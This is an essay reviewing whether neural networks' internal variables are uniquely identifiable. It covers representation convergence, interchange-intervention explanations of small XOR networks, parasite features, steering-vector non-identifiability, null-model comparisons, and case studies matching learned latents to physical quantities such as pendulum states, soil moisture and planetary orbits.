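In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some are trained on text and others on images. As evidence, they showed that the similarities between items in better language models more closely match those in vision models. They gave captions to the language model and the matching pictures to the vision model, then measured the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common.

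The highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten. With around 1,000 items, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement with some noise or as weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

In 2025 Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris ran a more demanding test. They learned to translate between the vectors of different text models without being told which vectors came from the same text, and the translated vectors were close to the correct ones. This would be very hard if the two spaces had unrelated shapes. But the test covered only text models, which may agree partly because they learn from similar text.

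In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that some of the apparent convergence came from the similarity scores, which tend to rise with network size. They corrected for this by comparing each score with those obtained after shuffling the inputs, which removed most of the convergence in global scores such as CKA. Text and image models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

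That does not rule out a narrower version of the hypothesis. But the narrower version offers little help in choosing coordinates, since every input can have the same neighbours in two models that store the information along completely different axes.

When a variable recurs across seeds, the seed can't have produced it. But networks trained on the same data with the same optimiser can share mistakes. If most photographs of cows show grass, every network may learn a variable that responds to grass and use it to recognise cows. Identifiability theorems could explain why the variable recurs, but they link it to a hidden cause in the world only if their assumptions hold. A variable can also recur without the networks using it, for instance because it is easy to compute from the input.

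### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is. Their method makes variants of each network by changing components that causal tests found irrelevant to the task. These variants should have the same interpretation as the original. The method then checks whether a network is closer to one of its own variants or to the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other. If the networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer.

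Sun and Toneva tried this on their permutation-checking networks, for which they had designed six algorithms. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflects broad similarities between different algorithms. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, Pythia models averaged 0.73 with one another and GPT-2 models averaged 0.92, but the average across the two families was 0.13. This fits earlier studies, which found that the families use different components for the task. A few pairs, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not certain why.

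The variants come from editing a network rather than training a new one, so they may resemble the original more than a separately trained network with the same algorithm would. If so, the method would report differences too readily, though the high scores within families suggest that the problem isn't severe. Because the method uses linear maps, it might also separate two networks that compute the same variable if one stores it along a line and the other along a curve.

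The method also depends on knowing which components are irrelevant, so an analyst has to do part of the usual analysis first. If it works, it could save a lot of effort. The analyst would still have to work out how Pythia-160M completes these sentences, but Sun and Toneva's results suggest that they could then apply the answer to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than ten times as large.

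## Intervention experiments with restricted choices of variable

When an alignment map can be any invertible function, interchange interventions can match a network to any algorithm for the task it solves. Researchers usually allow much less freedom, and look for an algorithm's variables in single neurons, in rotated coordinates, or in coordinates given by an invertible linear map. Many candidate explanations fail under these restrictions, but more than one usually passes, and an explanation that passes may still misdescribe the network.

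### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. Their first example is a network that computes XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. An explanation specifies which logic gates lead from the inputs to the output and which units act as those gates.

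Some researchers first search for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is deleted, and then interpret its units to find the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then tried to assign a logic gate to every unit in each circuit, counting activations above a cut-off as 1 and those below it as 0. The average circuit allowed 535.8 assignments, for a total of 45,543.

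Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for units where interchange interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR on this network, and both achieved perfect IIA. Together, the algorithms had 159 "minimal" mappings onto the network's units, a count that excludes any mapping contained in a broader one.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that leave out much of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

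Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had fewer units to spare. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. Training to a lower loss reduced it very little. Even random networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It has two layers of 128 units, then three layers of three units, then the output. They could search only the last part, from the first three-unit layer onwards, where they found 3,209 circuits. If the earlier part contains a valid circuit, it could continue into each of these, so the whole network would have at least 3,209. The problem isn't limited to logic gates, but the part they searched is barely bigger than the XOR network, so this is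 weak evidence about large models.

### Copies, rewritings and rivals

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different units. Finding one algorithm in two places is much less worrying than finding two algorithms. A network with spare units may compute the same thing twice, and a working circuit often still works after we add a connection that carries almost no signal.

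The paper's appendix gives enough detail about another XOR network to tell these cases apart. This network has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations in total, and the appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Many of the 24 differ only in their activation cut-offs. For example, one unit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. The unit means "neither input is 1" if the cut-off is high and "not both inputs are 1" if it is low.

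Other interpretations differ only in what a gate would output for a combination of values that no input produces. For example, "neither input is 1" can't be true while "not both inputs are 1" is false, but the list counts two gates as different even if they disagree only in that case. An interchange intervention could create that combination and distinguish the gates, but the circuit search doesn't use such interventions.

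If we merge interpretations that give every unit the same value on all four inputs, the 24 shrink to six. Three are left if we also ignore which first-layer unit has which label:

| One second-layer unit means | The other means | Interpretations listed |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs match | Not both inputs are 1 | 8 |
| The inputs match | The inputs differ | 8 |
| Both inputs are 1 | The inputs differ | 8 |

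All three are variants of one algorithm that starts from two facts: whether at least one input is 1, and whether both are.

The search that starts from algorithms gives a similar result. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four had perfect IIA in this network. One is "at least one, and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)", which is the same formula rewritten by a standard rule of logic. The other two are also rewritings of each other. They compute XOR in the same way as the first two and then check again that at least one input is 1. The four don't include "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which would be a real alternative because it has different intermediate variables. The four formulas have 12 mappings in total, so interchange interventions on single neurons nearly determine the algorithm here, and the main remaining uncertainty is its location.

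One network can't show that this is typical, but in the paper's standard setup, networks averaged 107,000 circuit interpretations but only 2.7 algorithms, with about 2.8 mappings each. The large counts therefore come mostly from the search that doesn't use interchange interventions. The averages don't show how many of a network's algorithms are rewritings of each other.

In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different algorithm.

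### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* shows how a search over rotations or linear maps can find a variable that the model doesn't use. The search can combine a direction that only distinguishes between inputs with one that changes the output.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂. The first is −1 if a sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second determines the verb. The model writes "are" if h₂ is positive and "is" if it is negative. If the sentence is about one person, h₂ is −1, so the model correctly writes "is". The activations are therefore (−1, −1) for a sentence about one man and (1, −1) for a sentence about one woman.

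Now suppose we use the coordinates z₁ = h₁ and z₂ = h₂ − h₁. The man's sentence has z = (−1, 0) and the woman's has z = (1, −2). If we copy the woman's z₁ into the man's sentence, we get z = (1, 0), which corresponds to h = (1, 1), and the model writes "are". The verb changes because changing z₁ while holding z₂ fixed changes h₂ by the same amount as h₁. The apparent link between gender and the number of the verb therefore comes entirely from our choice of coordinates.

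Limiting the search to rotations gives only partial protection. A swap along the diagonal between the two axes moves the man from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), exactly on the boundary between "is" and "are". If the unused coordinate instead runs from −3 to 3, the same swap moves the man from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the model writes "are". Tripling the unused coordinate changes none of the model's outputs, but it can determine whether a rotation finds the false variable. *Parasite Features* proves a general version of this result for linear maps and another, with stricter conditions, for rotations.

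The researchers tested the gender rule on Pythia-1B, which handles ordinary subject-verb agreement well. Their alignment maps rotated a whole layer and then applied a linear map to just two of the new coordinates. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, these maps made gender control the verb in new sentences, more strongly than rotations alone did. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well as the richer maps. In its best layer, a rotation raised the odds of the requested verb form about thirteenfold. This may mean rotations find parasite features too, though the researchers leave the cause open.

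The gender rule is an implausible account of how a model handles English. The same thing is harder to notice when the hypothesis is plausible. For example, a model doing two-digit addition might keep a variable that records whether to carry a one. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If we copy the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first, the answer should drop from 91 to 81.

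Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but earlier attempts to find the carry in it with rotations failed. With the slightly richer maps, the researchers achieved the predicted change on at least 96.6% of tests, which by the usual standard counts as finding the carry.

The researchers then deleted the two-dimensional subspace that the map had picked out. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces gave 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the small drop may be real. But if Llama needed this subspace to carry digits, accuracy should have fallen much further. The test isn't conclusive because, as the researchers note, models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

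In a further, more convincing check, the researchers trained new maps in which the same difference between inputs had to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. This worked at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Carrying a one would not change a sum by 7, for example, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry variable there.

They also propose diagnosing the problem by mapping the two-dimensional space. They moved randomly chosen prompts to points throughout it and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary number agreement, singular prompts lie where the model favours singular verbs, and plural prompts lie where it favours plural ones. For the carry, sums with and without a carry are separated along one diagonal, but both groups lie in a zone where the answer stays the same. Changing the answer by ten requires moving along the other diagonal.

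The researchers treat the right angle between these diagonals as a sign that the two directions are unrelated. However, a linear change of coordinates could remove the right angle. The part of the diagnosis based on which prompts lie in which output region is safer, because such a change couldn't alter those groupings.

The researchers do not define "unrelated" precisely and admit that doing so is hard. Gender and verb number are clearly separate in English, but a carry and a change of ten are closely connected in arithmetic, so the carry result depends on the follow-up tests. Those tests cover only the variable that this search found, so Llama might still represent the carry in some nonlinear way.

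### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Researchers had argued about a similar problem a few years earlier. According to *Parasite Features*, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues combined two directions, one that distinguishes inputs but has no effect on the output, and a "dormant" one that affects the output but doesn't normally vary with the input. Swapping values along the combined direction changes the output. They called this an interpretability illusion because the effect relies on the null space, the directions that later layers ignore.

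Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can also lie partly in the null space. Suppose a network stores a concept along (1, 1) and the next layer depends only on the second coordinate. The concept isn't an illusion just because its component along (0, 1) affects the next layer and its component along (1, 0) doesn't.

Changing coordinates supports Wu and colleagues on this point. In the coordinates h₁ − h₂ and h₂, the same concept lies along (0, 1) and has no null-space component. The null space is the same set of activations in both coordinate systems, but the size of a vector's component in it depends on which directions count as perpendicular. A better test is whether, without any intervention, the concept changes the quantity that the next layer uses. It does in Wu and colleagues' case but not in the illusion, and this result is the same in all linear coordinates.

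*Parasite Features* treats Makelov and colleagues' illusions as a special case of parasite features. The direction that distinguishes inputs doesn't have to lie in the null space. For instance, the model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she" but not to choose the verb. The direction that changes the output can also be active in ordinary use, so checking for dormant directions would miss some parasite features.

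### Steering vectors that seem interchangeable

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make text more formal, for example, researchers often take the average difference between activations on formal and informal prompts and add it at one layer. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that successful steering can't justify calling the vector the model's representation of formality, because many other vectors have nearly the same effect.

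The theoretical argument uses the Jacobian J from a layer's activations to the output scores. For small changes, steering with v shifts the scores by about Jv. If J sends some vector n to zero, steering with v + n has the same effect to this approximation. The model stays fixed, so this freedom to choose the steering vector is separate from the reparameterisations that rewrite the model's weights. But J differs between prompts, so n has to be in the null space of J for every prompt. A model with more possible tokens than activation coordinates may have no such n, in which case the equivalence can only be approximate.

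Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality, politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts and altered it by adding a random perpendicular vector. They then steered the model on 100 new prompts with the original and altered vectors, and scored the text with automatic classifiers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

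They also derived a second steering vector for each trait by finding the direction in which the activations varied most. Its cosine similarity with the first vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d stayed below 0.27. They concluded from this that the effect of steering doesn't identify a unique direction.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. In the main test, the added vector had length one, but the steering vector is an average difference between activations and may be much longer. If its length were 10, the addition would turn it by less than six degrees, so similar results would be unsurprising. Most random perpendicular vectors also lie outside the null space, so the test doesn't directly check the theory. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 94% of Llama's activation space is inert at the middle layer, based on how little activations vary along most directions. But adding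 a vector along such a direction may still have a large effect.

The pair with a cosine of −0.54 is also puzzling. Those vectors are about 123 degrees apart, and both were supposed to change the text's sentiment. If one strongly promoted positive sentiment, the other should probably have opposed it. Similar scores could mean that neither vector had much effect, since two ineffective vectors would also pass this test.

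A separate test measured the output scores directly, using perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the scores by a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by a further 118, so the two versions were far from equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores even more. Length alone would predict this, because a random vector of the same length is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, which makes the replacement a change about √2 times as long as adding the perpendicular vector. If only length mattered, adding the perpendicular vector would move the scores about 0.71 times as far as the replacement does. The ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73 for Qwen, but between 0.47 and 0.68 for Llama, which length alone doesn't explain. In another test, on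 prompts like those used to compute the vectors, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

The experiments therefore don't show that steering vectors are freely interchangeable. They also aren't needed for the narrower claim that successful steering doesn't prove a model represents a concept along the vector. Joshi and colleagues point out that a vector may affect several concepts at once or work through a route the model doesn't normally use. They call the vector a control handle, and would call it a variable of the model only if it also worked on other kinds of text, affected little else, and combined sensibly with other interventions.

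### Comparing the result with a null model

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that shares some authors with the XOR study, argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In its example, BERT, an older language model, was given random weights and run on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations, but some effects are well above chance and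 still no larger than in a random network. For these, the paper recommends comparing the network with a null model, a version of it that lacks the supposed mechanism.

Random weights are the simplest null model. One can also randomise a single block, shuffle the labels, use a partly trained copy or apply a random rotation to a layer. This needn't take much compute, since 20 random copies are enough to allow a p-value as low as 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

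But the null model has to suit the claim. A random rotation is a good test of whether single units are special, but it can't test a variable found by searching over all rotations, because the search can undo the random rotation. Random weights probably wouldn't expose the carry-one parasite either. Training may have created both the direction that distinguishes the sums and the one that changes the answer, so a random network could fail the test even though the trained one has no carry variable there. The useful comparison here was with an algorithm that the model surely doesn't use, such as one that changes the answer by 7.

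The paper proposes treating interpretation as statistical inference. Researchers would state three things in advance: the questions an explanation has to answer, the explanations they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the error. With interchange interventions as the questions and D equal to 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, L is 1 minus IIA. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the researchers should report all of them, along with their uncertainty.

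How to choose between explanations that fit equally well depends on the method. Many different probes may fit the same data, and the usual remedy is to allow fewer kinds of probe. Causal experiments often face a different difficulty, because a network may have several pathways that are each enough to produce a behaviour. Deleting one pathway then changes little, and a wider range of interventions is needed to separate them. Narrowing the range can't help, because an explanation that correctly predicts the result of every intervention will still do so when there are fewer of them.

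Researchers using this framework still have to choose the questions and the permitted explanations. They could pick a list on which their preferred algorithm does best, but readers would at least see that the list was an assumption. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

### Do explanations have to be unique?

A pragmatist can accept all these results and deny that they matter much. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously. If two explanations both predict what a network will do and let us control it, we may not need to decide which is true. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations are useful for prediction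 and control.

In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a similar approach to interpretability as a whole. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would be progress towards a larger goal, and judge methods by results on those tasks rather than by internal scores such as reconstruction error.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is useful only if it carries over to the larger goal. Two explanations may do equally well on the task but differ on the cases that matter later. Joshi and colleagues cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which can fail when the kind of input changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic aim, but adds that a test of usefulness needs a null model, since a useless method can score well by luck.

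How much uniqueness matters therefore depends on how the rival explanations differ. The two rewritings of "at least one, and not both" predict the same outputs for the XOR network, so either can be used. Anyone can also use the carry-one map to change Llama's answer from 91 to 81, whether or not the map is a parasite. But an engineer who deleted the map's subspace to stop Llama from carrying would find that the model still gets 98.8% of its sums right.

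## Case studies that match learned variables to physical quantities

Researchers can estimate a pendulum's angle or the moisture in soil independently and compare the results with a network's internal variables, whereas no instrument can measure whether a language model has carried a one in an addition. Several groups have found close matches between internal variables and physical quantities, but a match can mean quite different things.

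### A mass on a spring

Suppose a one-kilogram mass moves on a spring with a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre, and someone can push it with a force u. The position p changes at the rate v, which is the velocity, and v changes at the rate −4p + u. Engineers write this as a state-space model:

x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

Here x is the state (p, v), x′ is its rate of change, and y is the output, which is the position. A has the rows (0, 1) and (−4, 0), B is the column (0, 1), and C is the row (1, 0).

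For any invertible matrix T, we can use Tx as the state instead of x, as long as we replace A by TAT⁻¹, B by TB and C by CT⁻¹. This similarity transformation leaves the output the same for every sequence of pushes. With z₁ = p + v and z₂ = p − v, for example, the model becomes

z₁′ = −1.5z₁ − 2.5z₂ + u
z₂′ = 2.5z₁ + 1.5z₂ − u
y = (z₁ + z₂)/2

Neither variable is now the position or the velocity. But the eigenvalues of A are ±2i in both versions, so both oscillate at 2 radians per second. The product CAB, the acceleration that one newton produces, is also 1 in both, so either version gives the mass.

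If training had produced the z equations, we could recover p and v from two outside facts. The output is the position, so p = (z₁ + z₂)/2. Velocity is the rate of change of position, so v = (z₁′ + z₂′)/2, which equals (z₁ − z₂)/2. In general, the learned C gives the first row of the matrix that undoes the mixing, and the learned CA gives the second.

Knowing only that the output is the position isn't enough to identify the pair as p and v, because p and p + v would be equally good. A preference for simple laws isn't enough either, because velocity and acceleration obey exactly the same equations as position and velocity when nobody pushes the mass.

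Someone who compares z with the real mass could make any of these claims:

| Claim | In the example | Changes of state that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| The state has the right number of dimensions | Both versions have two | Any smooth invertible map |
| We can compute the quantity from the state | Position is (z₁ + z₂)/2 | Any invertible map, though the formula may become complicated |
| The variable is the quantity | True of p, false of z₁ | Changes of unit |

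### SciNet and the planets

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built SciNet, which compresses observations of a system into a few latent neurons and uses only those to answer a question, such as where a pendulum will be in three seconds. They tried it on simulated data:

| System | Latent neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | 3 | One follows the damping, one the spring constant, and one stays nearly constant |
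| Two colliding particles | 1 | It follows the total angular momentum |
| One or two qubits (simple quantum systems) | Up to 5 or 9 | The error drops as the number rises to 2 for one qubit and 6 for two |
| Earth and Mars | 2 | Both are linear combinations of the planets' angles around the Sun |

The qubit result concerns only the number of dimensions, which agrees with quantum theory. Even this agreement depends on assuming a smooth decoder. Without that assumption, a single latent could encode all the values, for instance by interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 to make 0.1324.

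In the collision experiment, the learned representation has only one neuron, so there are no other variables to mix with it. To answer correctly, the network has to store an invertible function of the angular momentum in that neuron, which therefore matches the angular momentum up to a choice of scale.

The pendulum comes closer to a surprising match, since SciNet could have mixed the damping and the spring constant but represented them separately. However, Iten and colleagues had varied the two independently and trained SciNet to prefer independent latents. It is also hard to say exactly what the second neuron represents, which they call the spring constant in one place and the frequency in another. The frequency is √(κ − b²/4), where κ is the spring constant and b is the damping. Over the range of their data, changing b alters the frequency by at most 2%, so both names fit almost equally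 well.

In the planetary experiment, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. Iten and colleagues required each latent to change by a constant amount per week. The direction of Mars doesn't change this steadily, because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. In the simulation, which used circular orbits, the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun do advance steadily, by about 6.9 and 3.7 degrees per week. But so do their sum, by 10.6 degrees, and their difference, by 3.2, so SciNet's latents could be mixtures of the two angles. We can compute the angle of Mars from these latents even though neither one equals it.

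Iten and colleagues describe the result as a switch to a heliocentric representation, like the one Copernicus made. That description seems too strong. Earth's angle as seen from the Sun is the Sun's angle as seen from Earth plus 180 degrees, so the input already contained one of the two heliocentric angles, up to a constant.

An Earth-centred theory can use the same two angles. In the ancient scheme, Mars moves around a small circle whose centre moves around the Earth. The centre's angle around the Earth is Mars's angle around the Sun, and Mars's angle on the small circle is Earth's angle around the Sun plus 180 degrees. If the circles have the right sizes, both theories predict the same directions from the same latents, so we can't tell from the latents which body is at the centre.

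*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeats this experiment with a learned differential equation for the latents. The learned equation gave each latent a constant speed, and the latents were again linear combinations of the two angles. In 2026, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues avoided such mixing for mass and charge by choosing experiments that each depend on only one quantity. Iten and colleagues accept that some such choice is unavoidable. In their view, researchers decide what makes a parameterisation good, and this is not a property of the physical system.

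### Pendulums on video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, started from raw video of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames. They trained a network to predict the next frames through a latent vector that was much longer than necessary. They then estimated how many dimensions the latent vectors filled by measuring how the number of neighbours within a small distance r of a point grows with r. This number grows in proportion to r on a curve and to r² on a surface. Finally, they trained a second network to compress the latent vectors into the estimated number of variables.

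A double pendulum has four state variables, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. Chen and colleagues' method estimated the number at 4.7 (Columbia Engineering, 2022). They round to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, which gives 4, whereas ordinary rounding would have given 5. The method therefore needed some physics to get the right answer, and the rule isn't safe in general. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) assigns three dimensions to the flow behind a cylinder, which the rule could not produce.

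Later estimates are better. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports 4.02 for the double pendulum, compared with 3.52 for the older method in the same test.

The true dimension doesn't depend on coordinates, but the estimate can, because it uses distances between latent vectors. For example, if 10,000 points are spread over a square and we shrink one axis a millionfold, the points lie in such a thin strip that each one's nearest neighbours are almost all to its left or right. The estimate would then be close to 1, though the points still fill two dimensions.

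Columbia Engineering reports that two of the four variables its program found for a double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Restarting the program gave the same number of variables, but different ones.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear network to compute textbook quantities from the learned variables. For a single pendulum, the errors were about 6 degrees for the angle and 43 degrees per second for the angular velocity. For the double pendulum, they were about 10 degrees for each arm's angle, and about 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two angular velocities. This shows that the learned variables contain the textbook quantities at least roughly, but extracting them may depend heavily on the network's flexibility.

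Many pairs of variables other than angle and angular velocity would describe a pendulum equally well, but some plausible pairs would not. Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy as an alternative. These energies are the same whether the pendulum is left or right of centre and whichever way it is moving, so up to four different states share the same pair of values.

The 2024 papers look for variables that change smoothly over time. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* shows that requiring smoothness turns disorganised trajectories into orderly ones, which makes the variables easier to study. The requirement doesn't make the variables unique, since any smooth invertible function of them is also smooth. It can also exclude the textbook choice. If a pendulum swings all the way round, its angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0, so no continuous variable can equal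 the angle throughout. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* acknowledges that its variables don't correspond directly to the standard ones.

### Soil moisture in a river model

Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, studied a network that predicts river flow. An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time, updating a memory vector called the cell state. The inputs to their network were a year of daily rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation, plus fixed facts about the catchment, the area that drains into the river. The study covered 669 catchments in Great Britain. The inputs did not include soil moisture or snow depth.

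Linear probes could estimate soil moisture and snow from the cell state. The median correlations across catchments were 0.85, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.77 for soil moisture in four layers, from the surface down. The median for snow was 0.84 across the 33 catchments with enough snow to matter. Lees and colleagues say the probe therefore explains 84% of the variation in snow, but explained variation is usually calculated as the square of the correlation, which gives about 71%.

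The probes' targets were soil moisture and snow values from ERA5-Land, which reconstructs them from weather data with a physical model rather than measuring them in the field. The experiment therefore shows that one model's state predicts the output of another model driven by the same weather. Tests against satellite-based estimates gave similar results but lower correlations.

Lees and colleagues ran two controls, shuffling the data between catchments and shifting them in time. Correlations fell, so the probes had picked up information about particular places and dates. But this doesn't show that learning to predict river flow created the soil-moisture signal. Soil moisture depends heavily on recent rain, and a recurrent network with random weights can also retain traces of it. Probing an untrained LSTM on the same weather data would be a more direct test, in line with the null models that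 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

The probes also recovered changes in soil moisture better than its absolute level. In one dry catchment in Norfolk, the predictions rose and fell at the right times but stayed centred on the average for Great Britain. A nonlinear probe did better, so the cell state contains more information about the level than a single linear formula can extract.

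Lees and colleagues found that cell 48 was one of the two cells with the most weight in the probe for snow. It varied in winter and hardly at all in summer. The LSTM's gates and nonlinear functions act on each cell separately, so the cells form a privileged basis, as ReLU units do. It is therefore reasonable to ask what cell 48 does in this particular network. But the probe also used other cells, and correlation can't show whether the LSTM uses cell 48 as a measure of snow when it predicts river flow.

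### Flow through porous material

Jacobsen and Duraisamy (2022), in *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders*, had a simpler task because they knew exactly which parameters had generated the data. They simulated fluid flowing through porous material from a well in one corner to a well in the opposite corner. Two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, determined how easily fluid could pass through each part of the material. They gave a variational autoencoder the pressure and velocity on a 65-by-65 grid, but not the parameters.

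With the usual Gaussian prior, the latents can be rotated mixtures of θ₁ and θ₂, as in the ball example. This doesn't always happen, because the encoder treats the uncertainty in each latent as independent, which can favour particular axes. In the paper's 2021 preprint, a run with Gaussian parameters separated θ₁ and θ₂ almost perfectly.

Jacobsen and Duraisamy made separation more likely by letting the network learn a prior that isn't symmetric under rotation. Labelling about 1% of the samples with their true parameters worked more consistently. A few labels can help a lot because little is left to determine. In two dimensions, two noiseless labelled samples fix any rotation or reflection, provided they don't lie on the same line through the origin.

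With labels, the claim that a latent is θ₁ is well supported, but θ₁ is itself partly a convention. It is the strength of one of two fixed patterns in the simulated material. The simulation could have produced exactly the same material using two mixtures of those patterns, with correspondingly mixed parameters. Someone testing a real sample could measure its permeability at each point, but θ₁ would be undefined until they chose the patterns.

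### Orbits and gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. The model predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then tested whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics.

A probe can't show what a network uses, so they looked instead at how it learned new tasks. They trained the transformer further on 100 small datasets, each built from a linear function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. A model that relied on these quantities should generalise similarly to an "oracle" that receives them directly. The transformer didn't, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

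They also trained the model to predict gravitational force, and then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of their distance. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions.

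The comparison with the oracle may be a little unfair. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, so the orbit may not contain enough information to determine the force, whereas the oracle is given the mass. The missing mass can't be the whole explanation, though, because three of the five formulas also leave out the distance, which the transformer could have computed from the positions.

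Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. It may instead have no law, since a formula search returns a formula whether or not there is a law to find. One of the results, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), stays between 0.54 and 1 whatever the mass is. Either way, the transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly but produced nothing like Newtonian force when it had to generalise.

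The test also depends on the choice of coordinates. A linear function of position and velocity is usually not a linear function of an orbit's size and shape, so a model that described orbits by their ellipses could do badly on it. Further training can also have different effects on two networks that compute the same function, as in the example of 3·ReLU(2x).

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own learned vector, so nothing in the architecture indicated which bins were close together. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the trained vectors had an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that this was too imprecise for calculating distances, although the model might have stored more precise positions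 in a nonlinear form.

They trained new transformers on a simpler problem, with one planet, a fixed solar mass and unbinned coordinates. They also varied the context length, the number of past positions that the transformer can use:

| Quantity that a linear probe reads | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

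Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian model, which computes forces, and a long context produces a Keplerian model, which fits ellipses. The Keplerian model made more accurate predictions.

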